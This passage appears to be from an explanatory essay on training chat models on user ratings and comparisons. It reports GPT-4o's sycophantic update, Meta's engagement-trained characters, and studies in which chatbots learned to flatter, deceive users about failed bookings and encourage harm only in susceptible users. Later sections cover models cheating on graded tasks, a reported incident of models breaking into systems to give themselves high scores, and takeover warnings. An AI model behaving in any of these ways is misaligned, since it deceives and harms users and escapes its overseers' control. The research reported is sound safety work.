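| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | |

Almost all of the comparisons involve *c*, but the starting model hardly ever produces *c*, and the limit on training keeps *c* rare. Training can therefore only shift the model between *a* and *b*. It results in *b*, because *b* loses to *c* slightly less often, even though *a* is more than six times as good for users on average. With β at 10 and a similar population, *a* is about 600 times as good as *b*.

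The example works because *c* is common in the comparisons and rare in the model's output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). (Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.) They studied standard training with a cap on rewards. When the comparisons have the same distribution as the starting model's responses, the distortion from this training grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. When the distributions differ, distortion grows roughly as β × *B* in a representative setting, where *B* limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and conclude that standard training is a decent way to serve users on average.

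That correction seems fair, and it gives companies a reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing comparisons from a very different one. It doesn't remove the basic loss, since no method can recover information that the comparisons don't contain. But all of these figures are for the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

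Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Arena, whose votes come from people with very different tasks. Its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The ranking can depend heavily on which pairs of models the site compares.

A system that knows something about its users can avoid part of the problem by giving different users different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that, given enough data, achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the system is free to provide it, distortion for that group approaches 1.

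Researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. It learned from one simulated comparison per person, and they measured satisfaction using ratings they had held back. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A chat model could likewise give different users different responses, but a town has to make one decision about a bypass for all its residents.

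### Error, difference and intensity

To use a 60–40 vote as evidence of what people want, an observation model has to separate mistakes about a shared question, differences in what people want, and how strongly they want it. The table shows how each can produce the same count. It assumes that people judging a fact make a fresh judgement each time, and that people who know what they want give the same answer every time.

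| Why 60 out of 100 chose A | Share who would give the same answer again | Better option on average |
|---|---|---|
| All are judging one fact, and each is right 60% of the time | 52% | A, almost certainly |
| 60 want A and 40 want B, equally strongly | 100% | A |
| 60 want A, and 40 want B three times as strongly | 100% | B |

Asking the same people twice can separate errors from real differences in what people want, which can't be done by collecting more single answers from new people. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. Community Notes similarly uses people's repeated ratings to infer their viewpoints, though its formula doesn't estimate how much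 anyone would gain or lose from a note.

Repeating the question doesn't distinguish the last two rows of the table, because people with firm preferences give the same answer however much is at stake. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. Choices between gambles can show how much a resident cares about the bypass compared with, say, a new swimming pool. Neither method shows how one resident's gain compares with a neighbour's loss.

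The designer has to choose a common scale for that comparison. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one person's wishes can count. Adding the utilities up is another choice, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice between gambles. If society also treats people alike, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is, its ranking must follow the sum of people's utilities.

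Some people reject the sum because it ignores how evenly satisfaction is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. An official who thinks the forty households beside the bypass should outweigh the sixty has to argue for both the scale and the rule, because the ballots are equally consistent with any choice she makes.

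## What happened when chat systems were trained on user ratings

Companies that run chat systems collect huge numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and some have trained models on them. OpenAI and Meta have each published an account of an update that went wrong, and researchers have studied similar training with simulated users.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

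OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data.

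OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It still considered the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

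Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. In an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 1.2 points. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.6 after all three.

Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the model. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update based on the users' response. A trial that counts thumbs-ups is unlikely to reveal that a model flatters too much if people give thumbs-ups for flattery.

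OpenAI later called the launch a mistake and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. This position is close to the argument for treating ratings as evidence. But one remedy in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better indicator of what people want, but training a model to maximise it would still make an indicator the goal.

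OpenAI has not said what happened when it removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. Research on other models gives some support to both sides. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how flaws in human feedback can lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. It also derives a correction designed to keep the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training, while keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary training would produce.

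*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy to an earlier stage of training. It examines three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers released a copy after each stage. Sycophancy arose mainly while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Both findings could be right, since ratings can amplify a tendency a model already has. The open models' preference training used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the results don't directly show the effect of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

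### Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters. The developers' stated goal was engagement, and they judged each public release by comparing, for a week, users who had the new model with users who kept the old one. They measured *engagement breadth*, roughly how often users were active during the week, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of use among those who were active.

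The team couldn't train the model directly on these figures, so it built a reward model as a stand-in, based mainly on trained annotators' judgments of which of two responses was more engaging. The team then checked each new version by its *win rate*, which is how often the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50 to 65 per cent on conversations from real users.

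Version 12 reached a win rate of 70.7 per cent, but in the live test engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth rose by only 0.05 per cent. The learned score had risen despite a decline in what it stood for, as Goodhart's law would predict. The model also began using far more emojis. On conversations from internal testing its win rate was only 43.7 per cent, and Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They aim for about 60 per cent and try to stay below 65.

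This failure says little about thumbs-ups, because the score came mainly from annotators. The team looked at thumbs-ups separately, by training models to predict when users would give one. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the main reward model. But Nie and colleagues found biases that made them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning:

- **Late clicks:** users often ignore an early clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the score favours long answers over questions.
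- **Goodbyes:** users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the score favours flattery.
- **Uneven ratios:** the balance of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict clicks by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the response.

The reward models also relied too much on how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

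An observation model is meant to capture how circumstances like these affect the chance of a click. Suppose 10 per cent of goodbyes get a thumbs-up but only 2 per cent of clarifying questions do. A rate of 4 per cent would then be high for a clarifying question but low for a goodbye. A system that accounted for this could compare each reply with others of its kind, much as YouTube's ranking model allowed for the length of a video.

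Meta instead optimized less strongly for predicted user reactions. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples. In this method, called *rejection sampling*, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system ranks them, and the new model learns to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. This limits the selection to responses that an existing model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing a model towards higher-scoring responses, including ones it would hardly ever have written before.

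Random disagreement between raters, which tends to average out, did much less harm than these biases. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair of responses. The researchers trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On unanimous pairs, both models' choices matched the annotators' verdicts about 71 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent before training.

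Seven of Meta's eight public releases increased engagement. But engagement, like ratings, is only an indicator of what people want. Someone who talks to a character every night may enjoy the company or may wish they could stop.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how badly training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then had it talk to more users. They tested 28 kinds of situation in four groups.

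| Situation | What users tended to reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A conversation after which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
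| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, learned it as well.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-style chats so that only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from background information, and it gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this harm.

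The attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even at three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead discouraged people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

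Suppose that in the booking task, users give a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time when the chatbot reports success and 20 per cent of the time when it reports an error. A chatbot that maximises thumbs-ups will report success whether or not it booked the ticket. A chatbot that uses thumbs-ups as evidence of what users want, and has a good model of what users can observe, will account for the fact that they can't see the error. It won't treat their approval of a false report as evidence that they are happy without a ticket, so it gains nothing by lying. The film assistant didn't plead for five stars for the same reason.

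These experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic, especially in the advice task. They argue that the lack of realism matters less if a few susceptible users are enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and programming answers.

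Batu El and colleagues at Stanford have since found a similar pattern when models compete for approval. In their study, reported in IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip*, two models wrote rival texts and a simulated audience chose the winner. After training, sales performance rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive claims by 14 per cent. In election messages, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. In social media posts, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. The last figure is a relative increase, so disinformation nearly tripled, but the initial amount may have been small.

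The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. One of their two training methods had a model imitate the winning texts, similar to how Meta selected training examples. Models trained by either method became more misleading as they got better at winning. Selecting examples may be gentler than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't remove the bias in what people choose.

### Reward models that report uncertainty

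OpenAI, Meta and the researchers who used simulated users all trained models to raise a score. None of them also trained a model for comparison that used the same ratings to infer what people wanted, tracked its uncertainty and acted on both. Their results are therefore good evidence that treating ratings as the goal can go wrong, but they can't show that treating ratings as evidence in this way would have worked better.

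Some researchers have taken a step in that direction by making the reward model report how uncertain it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, bring several of these methods under one formula. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, *r*. The alternative gives a distribution of possible scores, for example by training several reward models and recording how much they disagree. Training then uses a lower, more cautious score:

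*r*_cautious = −β log E[e^(−*r*/β)].

If the possible scores follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

μ − σ²/(2β).

The number β sets how strongly training holds the chat model to its starting behaviour. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can replace the distribution of scores with a worse one, but faces a penalty that grows with the distance between the new distribution and the original. When β is very large, the penalty is so high that the opponent changes nothing, and the cautious score is the average. The penalty almost disappears as β gets close to zero, and the cautious score is then the lowest one that any reward model gave.

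Suppose ten reward models score two responses, one frank and one flattering. All ten give the frank response a 6. Eight give the flattering response an 8, and the other two give it a 0. The flattering response has the higher average, 6.4, so ordinary training would favour it. With β at 4, the second formula lowers its score to about 5, so the frank response scores higher.

Earlier experiments found that penalties of this kind reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. But a system that treated ratings as evidence of what people want would not apply the penalty. If the scores measured satisfaction, it would use the plain average. Hahami and colleagues also show that one standard Bayesian derivation of chat-model training gives a bonus for uncertainty, μ + σ²/(2β). The penalty comes from the imagined opponent and is a form of caution, like the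 worst-case rule that kept Rob out of the lava.

The uncertainty is also about the score rather than what a person wants. If all ten reward models learned from clicks people made at goodbyes, they may all give goodbyes high scores, and the penalty would be small because they agree. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that groups of reward models can share faults. Inferring what people want would require an explanation of why they click at goodbyes, which these methods don't provide.

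Even the ordinary uncertainty is hard to estimate. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent of its true value. Standard training also records only which response won, which makes the reported uncertainty less reliable. Hahami and colleagues mention a more promising use, which is to send uncertain cases to a stronger language model for a second judgement. This is more like the film assistant asking the household a question when the answer could change its choice.

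### Whether training on ratings creates a rating-seeker

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and that those processes need not have anything to do with reward. By this argument, a model trained on thumbs-ups does not necessarily aim to get them.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward arrives while the robot is handling rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training still hasn't given it a tendency to press the button. If its goal has become getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would weaken that goal.

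Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin, as strongly as for reward itself. This answers a possible objection that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal.

On this view, GPT-4o could have learned to agree with people without aiming for thumbs-ups, and it would then flatter them even when they couldn't rate its answers. The written reasoning in Williams and colleagues' experiments fits this view fairly well. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer.

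Training can also strengthen behaviour that doesn't affect the score. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model seemed to be copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

According to a later note, Turner's argument applies only to a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also had not analysed training that starts with a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and grades, so further training could strengthen reasoning about them from the beginning.

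A study from August 2026 suggests that models can learn to respond to grading itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on graded tasks, choosing the worst they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but the researchers could get it to help by saying that they would grade its work and making the grader visible. The model may have been pursuing a high grade, or graded tasks may have triggered habits it had learned in training, and its behaviour alone is consistent with both explanations.

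Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and proposed the approval-directed agent, is much more worried than Turner was in 2022. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

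Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing new models. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that the models found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and that they would lose marks if evaluators noticed. They broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about the evaluation. Within a week they had gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high scores.

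Models awarding themselves marks is closer to score-seeking than anything in the GPT-4o episode. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Models that award themselves marks have made that choice at least once, but one incident can't show how reliably they would make it. The scores came from a cybersecurity test, so the incident is only indirect evidence about training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

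According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano also qualified the warning, calling any figure for the risk a subjective opinion. The highest estimate, about 50%, applied only if companies developed AI as fast as they could.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 per cent, while several other companies' models had rates above 10 per cent. Training on scores evidently does not have to produce frequent cheating. But if penalties teach some models to hide their cheating, as Christiano fears, a low measured rate could also mean that some cheating went undetected.

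A model's goal can differ from its training signal even when a company uses ratings as evidence of what users want. The company could infer its users' preferences perfectly and train a model on a score based on them, but the model might still learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores in training. One alternative is for the system to infer users' preferences while it acts, as the Minecraft assistant did.
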